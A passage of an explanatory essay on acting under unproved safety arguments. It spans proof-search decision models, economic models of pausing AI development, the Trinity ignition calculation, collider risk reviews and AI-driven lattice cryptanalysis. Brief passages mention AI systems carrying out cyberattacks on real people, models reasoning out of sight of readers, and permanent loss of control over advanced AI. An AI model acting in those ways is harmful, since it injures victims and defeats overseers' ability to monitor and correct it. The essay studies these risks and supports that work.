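- A proof arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The developer proceeds and gains 10.
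- A refutation arrives with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The developer stops.
- Neither arrives, with probability 0.87. This includes 0.81 in which the property holds and 0.06 in which it fails, so the credence rises to 0.81/0.87, or 0.931.

If nobody proves anything within a year, the developer proceeds, because a credence of 0.931 is above the break-even level. The search is therefore worth 3.0 in all. The proofs contribute 0.9, and the cases in which nobody proves anything contribute most of the value, 8.1 − 6 = 2.1.

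With the two chances swapped, mathematicians would find a proof with probability 0.4 if the property holds and a refutation with probability 0.1 if it fails. The probability that the property holds and they find no proof is 0.54, and the probability that it fails and they find no refutation is 0.09. Finding neither therefore lowers the credence to 0.857. The developer stops unless a proof arrives, which happens with probability 0.36, so the search is worth 3.6.

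The developer thus needs to know whether proofs or refutations are easier to find, and experts can get this badly wrong. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, measures how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that ω is less than 3. Many computer scientists came to believe that it is exactly 2, and Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in this. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that an OpenAI model proved in November 2026 that ω is 9/4. He had never expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving that P differs from NP. If he was right, decades without a refutation were very weak evidence for the popular belief.

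### When to stop waiting

Waiting also costs money in salaries and idle machines. Suppose this cost is 1 per year, and the chances of finding a proof or refutation stay the same from year to year. The table gives the value of the next year's search, before subtracting its cost, after various numbers of years without either result.

| Silent years so far | Credence if refutations are easier | Value of next year | Credence if proofs are easier | Value of next year |
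|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 3.00 | 0.900 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 0.931 | 2.76 | 0.857 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 1.88 | 0.800 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 1.27 | 0.727 | 2.91 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.86 | 0.640 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.17 | 0.260 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 0.997 | 0.12 | 0.190 | 0.76 |

If refutations are easier, the developer searches for four years and then proceeds without a proof. From the second year on, the developer would proceed even without a proof, so only a refutation can change the decision. Another year of searching is then worth 0.4 × (1 − p) × 100, and the developer should stop once this falls below the loss from a year's delay. If proofs are easier, only a proof can change the decision, so another year is worth 0.4 × p × 10. The developer then searches for nine years and gives up.

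The same nine years without a result would therefore lead one developer to release the system and another to abandon it, although both began with a credence of 0.9. They disagree only about two probabilities that no one can measure. With testing, the developer can work out from the number of trials when the work will end and how much it will show. A proof search has no predictable end date, and the table assumes that the tenth year is as promising as the first. If mathematicians try their best ideas early, later years are worth less than the table suggests.

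Waiting also delays the benefits of proceeding, but only if the developer would otherwise have proceeded. These calculations leave out the later choices a developer gives up by releasing a system that nobody can withdraw.

### What society loses by waiting

For AI, the postponed benefits could be very large. The economist Charles Jones set economic growth against the risk of human extinction in a model that Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, summarises and extends. Society switches on an advanced AI for some number of years. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and the yearly risk of extinction is δ. Running the AI for one more year adds g × c × u′(c) to yearly wellbeing, where c is consumption, u(c) is the wellbeing it brings and u′(c) is the wellbeing from a little more of it. It also puts a fraction δ of all wellbeing at risk.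 The two balance when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. According to surveys, it is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people become richer. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, that takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If wellbeing levels off towards a maximum (a relative risk aversion of 2), it takes about four and a half years and carries a risk of about 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below today's value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

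Jones treats the risk as fixed, so waiting provides no new information. Houlden adds a six-month pause during which safety research lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and assumes AI-driven growth of 30%. The pause's effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. It helps only if wellbeing keeps rising fairly strongly with consumption and either society gives the future a lot of weight or the research achieves the larger reduction. Houlden urges caution about these numbers and later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length of pause.

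Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives a rule for when to stop waiting. In the model, safety research lowers the risk of a disastrous launch by a fraction k each year, and other dangers have a yearly probability m of ending civilisation. Waiting improves the chance of reaching a safe launch until the remaining launch risk P satisfies P/(1 − P) = m/k. If k is 10% and m is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to about 1%.

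Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an early book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues for much less patience in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, and assumes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Compared with never launching, launching now raises their life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one third.

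In Bostrom's model, when safety improves over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. Delays are longest when research moves at a moderate speed, because a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. If the initial risk is extremely high and there is almost no progress, however, the best choice is never to launch.

Binder's 1% limit and Bostrom's impatience differ mainly because of whose deaths they count against waiting. A remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death rate of about 2.5%. Using 2.5% as m in Binder's rule, with the same 10% rate of safety progress, raises the acceptable risk from 1% to 20%. Binder makes a similar point about actors who care mainly about their own survival. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and counting them would favour the lower figure.

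Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on building superintelligence, reject the argument even for people who are dying now. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on their book's website, recommends brain preservation to the sick as a better bet. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a chance of a cure. Their argument depends on superintelligence being very likely to kill everyone. Bostrom's case can hold even if the risk is high, but only if the promised medical benefits are real and otherwise out of reach.

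All these models treat safety progress as a steady reduction in risk. That may suit research that finds and fixes one fault after another. But if safety depends on a missing proof or theory, the risk could stay almost unchanged for ten years and then fall sharply in one. Binder's rule behaves strangely in that case, because the risk it accepts approaches 100% as k approaches zero. The rule counts only the chance of a safe launch and gives no value to a world that never launches. In the standard example, by contrast, a developer whose research has stalled can always stop, for a value of 0.

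### Funding safety research before anyone knows how well it works

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan notes that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, and calls this the paper's central unknown. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan assumes that a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. If all the danger came after that year, a 75% chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39%. If the research were a tenth as productive, the chance would still be about 71%.

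Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a regulator can commit to a plan without knowing the answer. Gan considers a single company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Over 18 months the company goes from an AI that can automate coding to one that surpasses top human experts, and the danger is that people permanently lose control of it. Part of the hazard builds up each month that a capable model exists, and part comes with each increase in capability. Safety knowledge reduces the hazard still to come.

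The 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate from data. The regulator tries to lower it while limiting customers' loss to about two months of average service and delaying no capability by more than a year. Raising safety research's share of computing power to a constant 14.8%, by reducing service to customers, lowers the probability to 58%. Doing more of that research early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service, because early knowledge protects against more of the later hazard. In the best plan of this kind, safety research begins with more than a third of all computing power. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

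Gan then has the regulator choose fixed shares before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is correct. The descriptions differ, for example, in how productive the research is and how well its lessons carry over to stronger models. In the ten where safety research doesn't also make models more capable, the fixed plan does almost as well as the plan an informed regulator would choose from the same options. The difference is at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. If safety research does speed up capability, the fixed plan can do 5.9 points worse when customers can immediately use computing power freed at the end of development. The regulator could avoid this whole loss by knowing in advance whether the spillover exists, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

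People can act well here without first resolving the uncertainty, because nearly the same plan is best whatever the answer. But even the best plans leave a high probability of catastrophe when the starting figure is 75%. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge accumulates smoothly with effort. If the missing piece is a theorem, a company could use a third of its computing power to look for it and have nothing usable when the 18 months end.

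### Whether AI has shortened the wait

In 2026, AI greatly shortened the wait for answers to precisely stated mathematical problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results its models had produced. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximation a standard method gives is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it in every case unless P equals NP. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof rushed to publish a milestone of their own. In November Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader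 form of the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean.

Such results should change the numbers in the proof-search example. If AI raises the yearly chance of a proof from 0.1 to 0.5 when the property holds, and the chance of a refutation from 0.4 to 0.8 when it fails, a year of searching is worth 7.0 instead of 3.0. A developer whose safety argument depends on a conjecture stated as exactly as the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture now has a much better reason to wait a year than it would have had in 2024.

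But the Unique Games problem was already precisely stated, so Lean could check every step OpenAI's models took towards solving it. Aaronson remarks that everyone who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position as the mathematicians whose life's work the models finished. When the missing piece is a definition of alignment, nobody yet has a precise statement to prove. A model could propose many definitions and prove theorems about each, but Lean cannot check whether any of them describes what people want from an AI system.

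A correct proof may also come without the understanding a developer needs. The day after OpenAI's release, almost no human had understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. That hardly matters to someone who only needs to know that a statement is true, but it matters more when the next step is to build something. Another of the October results shows that a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently given access to the right source of classical information, but the paper gives no efficient way to construct that source. Similarly, a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would show that short explanations of surprising circuits exist, but researchers might still have to find the explanations for a real network.

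Progress towards a theory of how trained networks work has been slower. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain completely what happens inside AI models. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the need for partial tools has become more urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what the models write may miss problems. The team also has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

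These decisions don't show that a full explanation is impossible, and some researchers have become more hopeful. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because they could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model. Cammarata attributes this to that model's design and the weak tools of the time. With ordinary design improvements and the same network size and training data, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

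Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to predict what a whole language model will do in untested situations. A developer who waits for that kind of theory has no equivalent of the 3/n rule for estimating how much another year of waiting would help. Anthropic's team, by contrast, has chosen tools it expects to use within 18 months.

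## Proceeding on an unproved argument: the first atomic test, particle colliders and cryptography

Developers who decide not to wait for a proof rely on an argument that might be wrong. Physicists did so before the first atomic explosion and again before they started two powerful particle colliders. In each case, a mistake could in principle have destroyed the world. Cryptographers do so constantly, because nobody has proved that any practical public-key cipher is secure. However, they can usually replace a cipher that fails.

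### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the neighbouring air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this would not happen, but physicists kept returning to the question until the first test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

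The best-known account of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test, though physicists had worked on the problem before the test. The report compares how fast heated air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses it, mainly because its electrons emit radiation that escapes. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

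Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse in such conditions, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. They argued that no bomb then under consideration could produce that temperature, and that a further form of energy loss would protect the atmosphere even from a far larger bomb.

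At a safety factor of 1.6, fusion would have to release energy 60% faster than "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumed before energy gains matched losses. Whether that margin is comfortable depends on how far the assumed rate exceeded the real one, which was a judgement about nuclear theory. The paper also could not rule out that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

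A few scientists and officials in a secret wartime project decided to go ahead, and accounts conflict about the standard of safety they required. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory responsible for early bomb research, recalled in *Atomic Quest* (1956) that he had wanted a firm and reliable conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, and that without one nobody should ever make them. But in 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

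About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths. But it is unclear where such a probability could have come from. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, and converting that into a chance of disaster also requires estimating how likely the theory is to be wrong. In 1976, Bethe responded to an article that took the danger seriously, maintaining that ignition had never been possible.

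Compton had weighed the danger of igniting the atmosphere against the prospect of a Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. No one outside the project had a say in whether to proceed, and nobody could have stopped the fire once it started.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a black hole or tip empty space into a lower-energy state. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the usual kinds. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it consumed the Earth.

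The laboratory's director asked four physicists to assess these scenarios. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Frank Wilczek and Jack Sandweiss argued from theory that dangerous strangelets were very unlikely to exist and that hot collisions were poorly suited to producing them. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei such as iron, have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it.

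This evidence turns part of an open theoretical question into an empirical one, because similar collisions have already happened in nature. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would move through the lunar soil at nearly the speed of light and might break up before it stopped, whereas one made at RHIC could be almost at rest because the beams meet head-on. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some strangelets would also be slow. Stars would absorb these and explode, and since astronomers see few stellar explosions, the risk from RHIC must be below about two in a hundred million.

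Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that nobody had settled what level of risk would be acceptable. With six billion people alive, even a chance of two in a hundred million allows an average of 120 deaths, and the most conservative bound in the Brookhaven group's work allowed 60,000. These figures were upper limits, and the group relied mainly on its theoretical arguments, but Kent argued that the astronomical bounds were not reassuring by themselves. He calculated that matching existing policy on radiation hazards would require a yearly risk of no more than about one in 10¹⁵, even ignoring future generations.

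The European laboratory CERN faced similar fears before it started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Some theories with extra dimensions implied that the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had predicted that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, but no one had observed this. In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

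The Earth's survival did not prove the LHC safe, because black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the planet, while the LHC could make some slow enough to stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Giddings and Mangano found that in some theories the black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would outlast the Sun. In the others they would grow quickly, but then those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers know to be very old. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. Their argument still depends on a correct account of how black holes absorb matter and of what cosmic rays consist of, but no longer on Hawking's prediction.

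Any argument from survival has a subtler problem, which is that even if such disasters were common, the only people left to discuss them would be on planets that had escaped so far. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this in 2005 using the Earth's age. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most once per billion years.

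The laboratories and their governing bodies decided whether to proceed at both colliders. Unlike the Los Alamos physicists, they published the safety arguments beforehand, so outsiders could look for mistakes. Reviewers at both Brookhaven and CERN concluded that there was no danger, without comparing a probability with a limit agreed in advance. Operators could switch the machines off at any time, but that would not have removed a strangelet or black hole that had already formed.

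### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a very small risk estimate depends on the calculation behind it being right. A reader given a risk of one in a billion also has to consider that the calculation may be wrong.

Disaster can happen in two ways that do not overlap: with the argument sound, or with the argument flawed. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of disaster together with a sound argument is P(disaster | sound) × P(sound), where the vertical bar means "given that". The same holds for a flawed argument. Adding the two gives

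P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) P(flawed).

Suppose the claimed risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. Then

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation until the claimed risk is one in a trillion would leave the answer practically unchanged.

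In the standard example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 100 hardly matters beside a gain of 10. If the loss were 10 million, the expected loss would be 0.01 at the claimed risk of 1 in a billion, and the developer would proceed. But at the corrected risk of 1 in 100,000, the developer would stop, because the expected loss would be 100, which exceeds the gain.

#### Estimating how often arguments fail

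Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg separate an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation, any of which can fail. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was no more than a few hundred million years old, far less than its real age, partly because nobody knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had treated one form of lithium as inert. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric ones.

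Published papers give a rough base rate for work flawed enough to deserve retraction. Murat Cokol and colleagues counted 596 retractions among about 9.4 million biomedical papers from 1950 to 2004, or about 6 in 100,000. They estimated that between 10,000 and 100,000 of the papers, or about 0.1% to 1%, deserved retraction. The example's 1 in 1,000 is therefore at the low end of that range.

Newer evidence from mathematics gives a similar range. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and OpenAI has since retracted three because of a sign error. That is 0.4% within about five weeks. All three were among the roughly 400 papers that came without Lean code, so the rate for those is about 0.75%. Lean has had a soundness bug, and although it can catch a wrong sign, it cannot check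 whether physicists have understood nitrogen or whether a model fits a real machine.

Experts examine an argument about the end of the world more closely than an average biomedical paper, which should make flaws rarer, but such arguments often concern conditions that nobody has studied before. A second argument helps a great deal if it can fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in 90 million. Giddings and Mangano gained some of this protection by making an argument that did not rely on Hawking's. Two arguments that share a theory or a team give less protection, for the same reason that separately written flight software fails together more often than it would if the failures were independent.

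#### The objection that the last term is a guess

The 1 in 100 risk given a flaw isn't based on data. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and a mistake in LA-602 would not have made the air flammable. A physicist might put the risk given a flaw at one in a billion too, and then the correction disappears. Critics can also object that the formula would justify worrying about something as harmless as a new jam recipe, since an argument that the recipe won't destroy the world could contain a mistake.

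People have safely made millions of similar recipes, so the jam's risk would be negligible even without an argument. No such record existed for heating air to millions of degrees, and competent physicists had thought the danger worth calculating. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the second term stays below one in a billion only if the risk is less than one in a million even when the argument fails. Anyone who dismisses the correction needs some other reason to believe the risk is that low, and that reason is a second argument that might also be flawed.

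Direct testing avoids part of this problem because the 3/n bound from representative trials holds whether or not anyone's theory of the system is correct. The cosmic-ray evidence shares some of this advantage, but physicists need theory to show that the natural collisions are similar enough to those in the collider.

### Ciphers that rest on conjectures

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secrets over an open network. Each system uses a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. RSA uses multiplication. Multiplying 89 by 97 is much quicker than finding the factors of 8,633 by trial division. With two primes of about 300 digits, multiplying is still quick, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time.

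No one has proved that there is no fast way to find the private key in a public-key system. Anyone who guesses a key can quickly check whether it works, so if P equalled NP, there would also be a fast way to find it. A proof that the system is secure against every efficient attack would therefore prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. Proving that P differs from NP would not be enough to show that the system is secure, because a problem can be hard in rare cases and easy in most, and a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

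Many lattice schemes come with theorems, called security reductions, which show that breaking the cipher is at least as hard as solving some other problem. But the hardness of that other problem is itself a conjecture. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticises a well-known 2012 paper for claiming "very strong hardness guarantees" on this basis. The guarantee assumes that certain problems about ideal lattices, a highly structured family, are hard in the worst case, and the blog argues that no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption.

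Cryptographers trust a system mainly because many people have tried to break it and failed. For decades, the US standards agency NIST has chosen ciphers through open competitions, in which teams publish their designs and attack each other's. Surviving these attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, but the attacks do eliminate bad candidates. SIKE, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core.

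In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no deployed system depended on. According to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, from the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement.

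Designers also leave a margin. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit RSA number, using about 2,700 years of processor time spread over many machines. RSA keys in ordinary use have at least 617 digits. This margin protects against gradual improvements in factoring but not against a new kind of algorithm. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, and no practical key size would restore the old margin against such a machine. The remedy is a different cipher, so NIST began looking for replacements in 2016.

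### The lattice results of November 2026

NIST's main replacements, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The problem underlying ML-KEM, called learning with errors, is to find a set of secret numbers from many linear equations that contain them. School algebra would solve exact equations, but each of these is slightly wrong, and the algebra magnifies the errors until they hide the answer.

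A scheme with no further structure needs a large table of random numbers in its public key. The NIST standards save space by using an algebraic pattern in which a few numbers determine the rest. An ML-KEM key takes 1,184 bytes at the middle security level, while the comparable key of FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme, takes 15,632. The standards rely on the conjecture that attackers cannot exploit the pattern.

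On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results found by unreleased versions of its Claude models. The main one proves that a quantum computer can exploit the pattern, at least for extremely large lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a new panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time as roughly

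n^(poly(k) × log n).

n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks (the rank), and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the attack takes quasi-polynomial time in n, so it is slower than any polynomial-time attack but far faster than an exponential one. If every hidden constant were 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the attacker's work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps. The work for an exponential attack of 2ⁿ steps would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

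The constants are so large that CIRG estimate the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations on even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising the rank k from 2 to 3 or 4, which greatly increases the computation the new attack needs. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later comment by Scott Aaronson that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can make that computation grow more slowly with rank.

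The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG treat these failures as meaningful evidence of security and ask AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent. These records would help people judge how much a failed search should raise their confidence in a hardness conjecture.

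Other results from the same autumn came close to lattice cryptography without breaking it. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives an algorithm for a family of problems that includes ML-KEM's. The algorithm's running time is about 2 to the power n/(2 ln ln n), where n is now the total dimension. This is less than exponential, but ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million, so the saving grows extremely slowly.

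*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a problem closely related to learning with errors. Its main result came from ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. Turning the algorithm into an attack would require either many more clean quantum states than known methods can extract from the equations, or a version of the algorithm that needs fewer. *Beyond LWE* (2026) had already examined which post-quantum assumptions would remain plausible if this type of problem became easy.

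#### Whether to keep deploying

Anthropic said the attack lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards, although Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, starting with critical systems.

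CIRG favours adopting the cipher faster, even though someone has just weakened the theory behind it, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Stopping is worth 0 in the standard example, but here it leaves an organisation exposed to that quantum risk, because it keeps using RSA or something similar. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) recommends that people who already use the lattice standards do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce a mistake that exposes more data than the attack does.

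CIRG expect the attack to improve and say the key question is whether improvements will make real systems easier to break. They advise choosing the highest security level an application can support and building software so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. They also encourage hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. NIST has already selected HQC, a backup that does not use lattices.

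In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) says he thinks NIST accepted an unnecessary risk. When NIST chose the structured schemes, he asked why it didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. His complaint is reasonable where a few thousand extra bytes make little difference. On small devices and busy servers, though, larger keys might have delayed the move away from RSA, which is also a risk.

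### Weaknesses in ciphers already in use

A separate set of discoveries has strained the practice of testing cryptography through public attack. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each company's tests of unreleased models had exposed mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic systems that people use online. These flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have given the US government the details, but have not publicly named the affected systems.

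Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from official advice that the 256-bit elliptic curves used across the internet are probably broken or much weaker than believed. If so, a hybrid of such a curve and ML-KEM now relies mainly on ML-KEM and has lost much of the benefit of combining the two.

Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the weak systems. But it also stops outside cryptographers from checking the findings or telling users how worried to be, and public checking was the reason to trust these systems in the first place.

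Replacing a cipher also takes time. Cloudflare (2026), which handles a large share of web traffic and has worked on post-quantum cryptography for almost a decade, has moved its deadline for a full transition from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their transitions in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Some of the harm is permanent, because adversaries already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a new cipher can't protect those copies.

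### Protections that a one-way catastrophe would lack

When researchers broke SIKE and HAWK, they could publish their attacks, and cryptographers learned which kinds of design to avoid. If the Trinity test had ignited the nitrogen in the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to learn from it. Critics can still look for errors in a safety argument about such a disaster if they are allowed to see it, but they cannot test the argument by causing the disaster.

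Both fields use safety margins, but cryptographers can compare theirs with decades of attacks on many ciphers. They know roughly how fast factoring records have advanced and that a new idea occasionally eliminates a margin. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a single factor of 1.6 and no record of whether similar factors had proved too small.

Replacing a safeguard is useless once an event has destroyed everything the safeguard was meant to protect. Engineers can do something closer to a hybrid scheme by putting several barriers in front of an irreversible event, so that only one needs to hold. This works only if the barriers don't all depend on the same mistaken theory. An organisation that discovers it has made this mistake with ciphers can usually switch to another scheme, even if it has lost some secrets.

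Many failures of AI systems resemble a broken cipher, because the developer can withdraw the model and repair it. A permanent loss of control over a much more capable system would be closer to igniting the atmosphere. Developers facing that possibility would also lack the kind of evidence that reassured the collider physicists, who knew that the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

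## Going ahead in stages

Developers who lack the kind of natural evidence the collider physicists had must produce their own. One way is a staged commitment, in which the developer divides the project into steps, starting with one that can do only limited damage. After each step, the developer studies the result and decides whether to continue, repeat the step or stop. Drug companies work this way when they give a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients. The method works only if a small step can reveal the dangers of a large one and the developer can still stop after taking the small step.

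### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* established the idea in 1974. Both papers dealt with the destruction of natural areas, and Henry considered a ring motorway that would cut through public forests around Paris.

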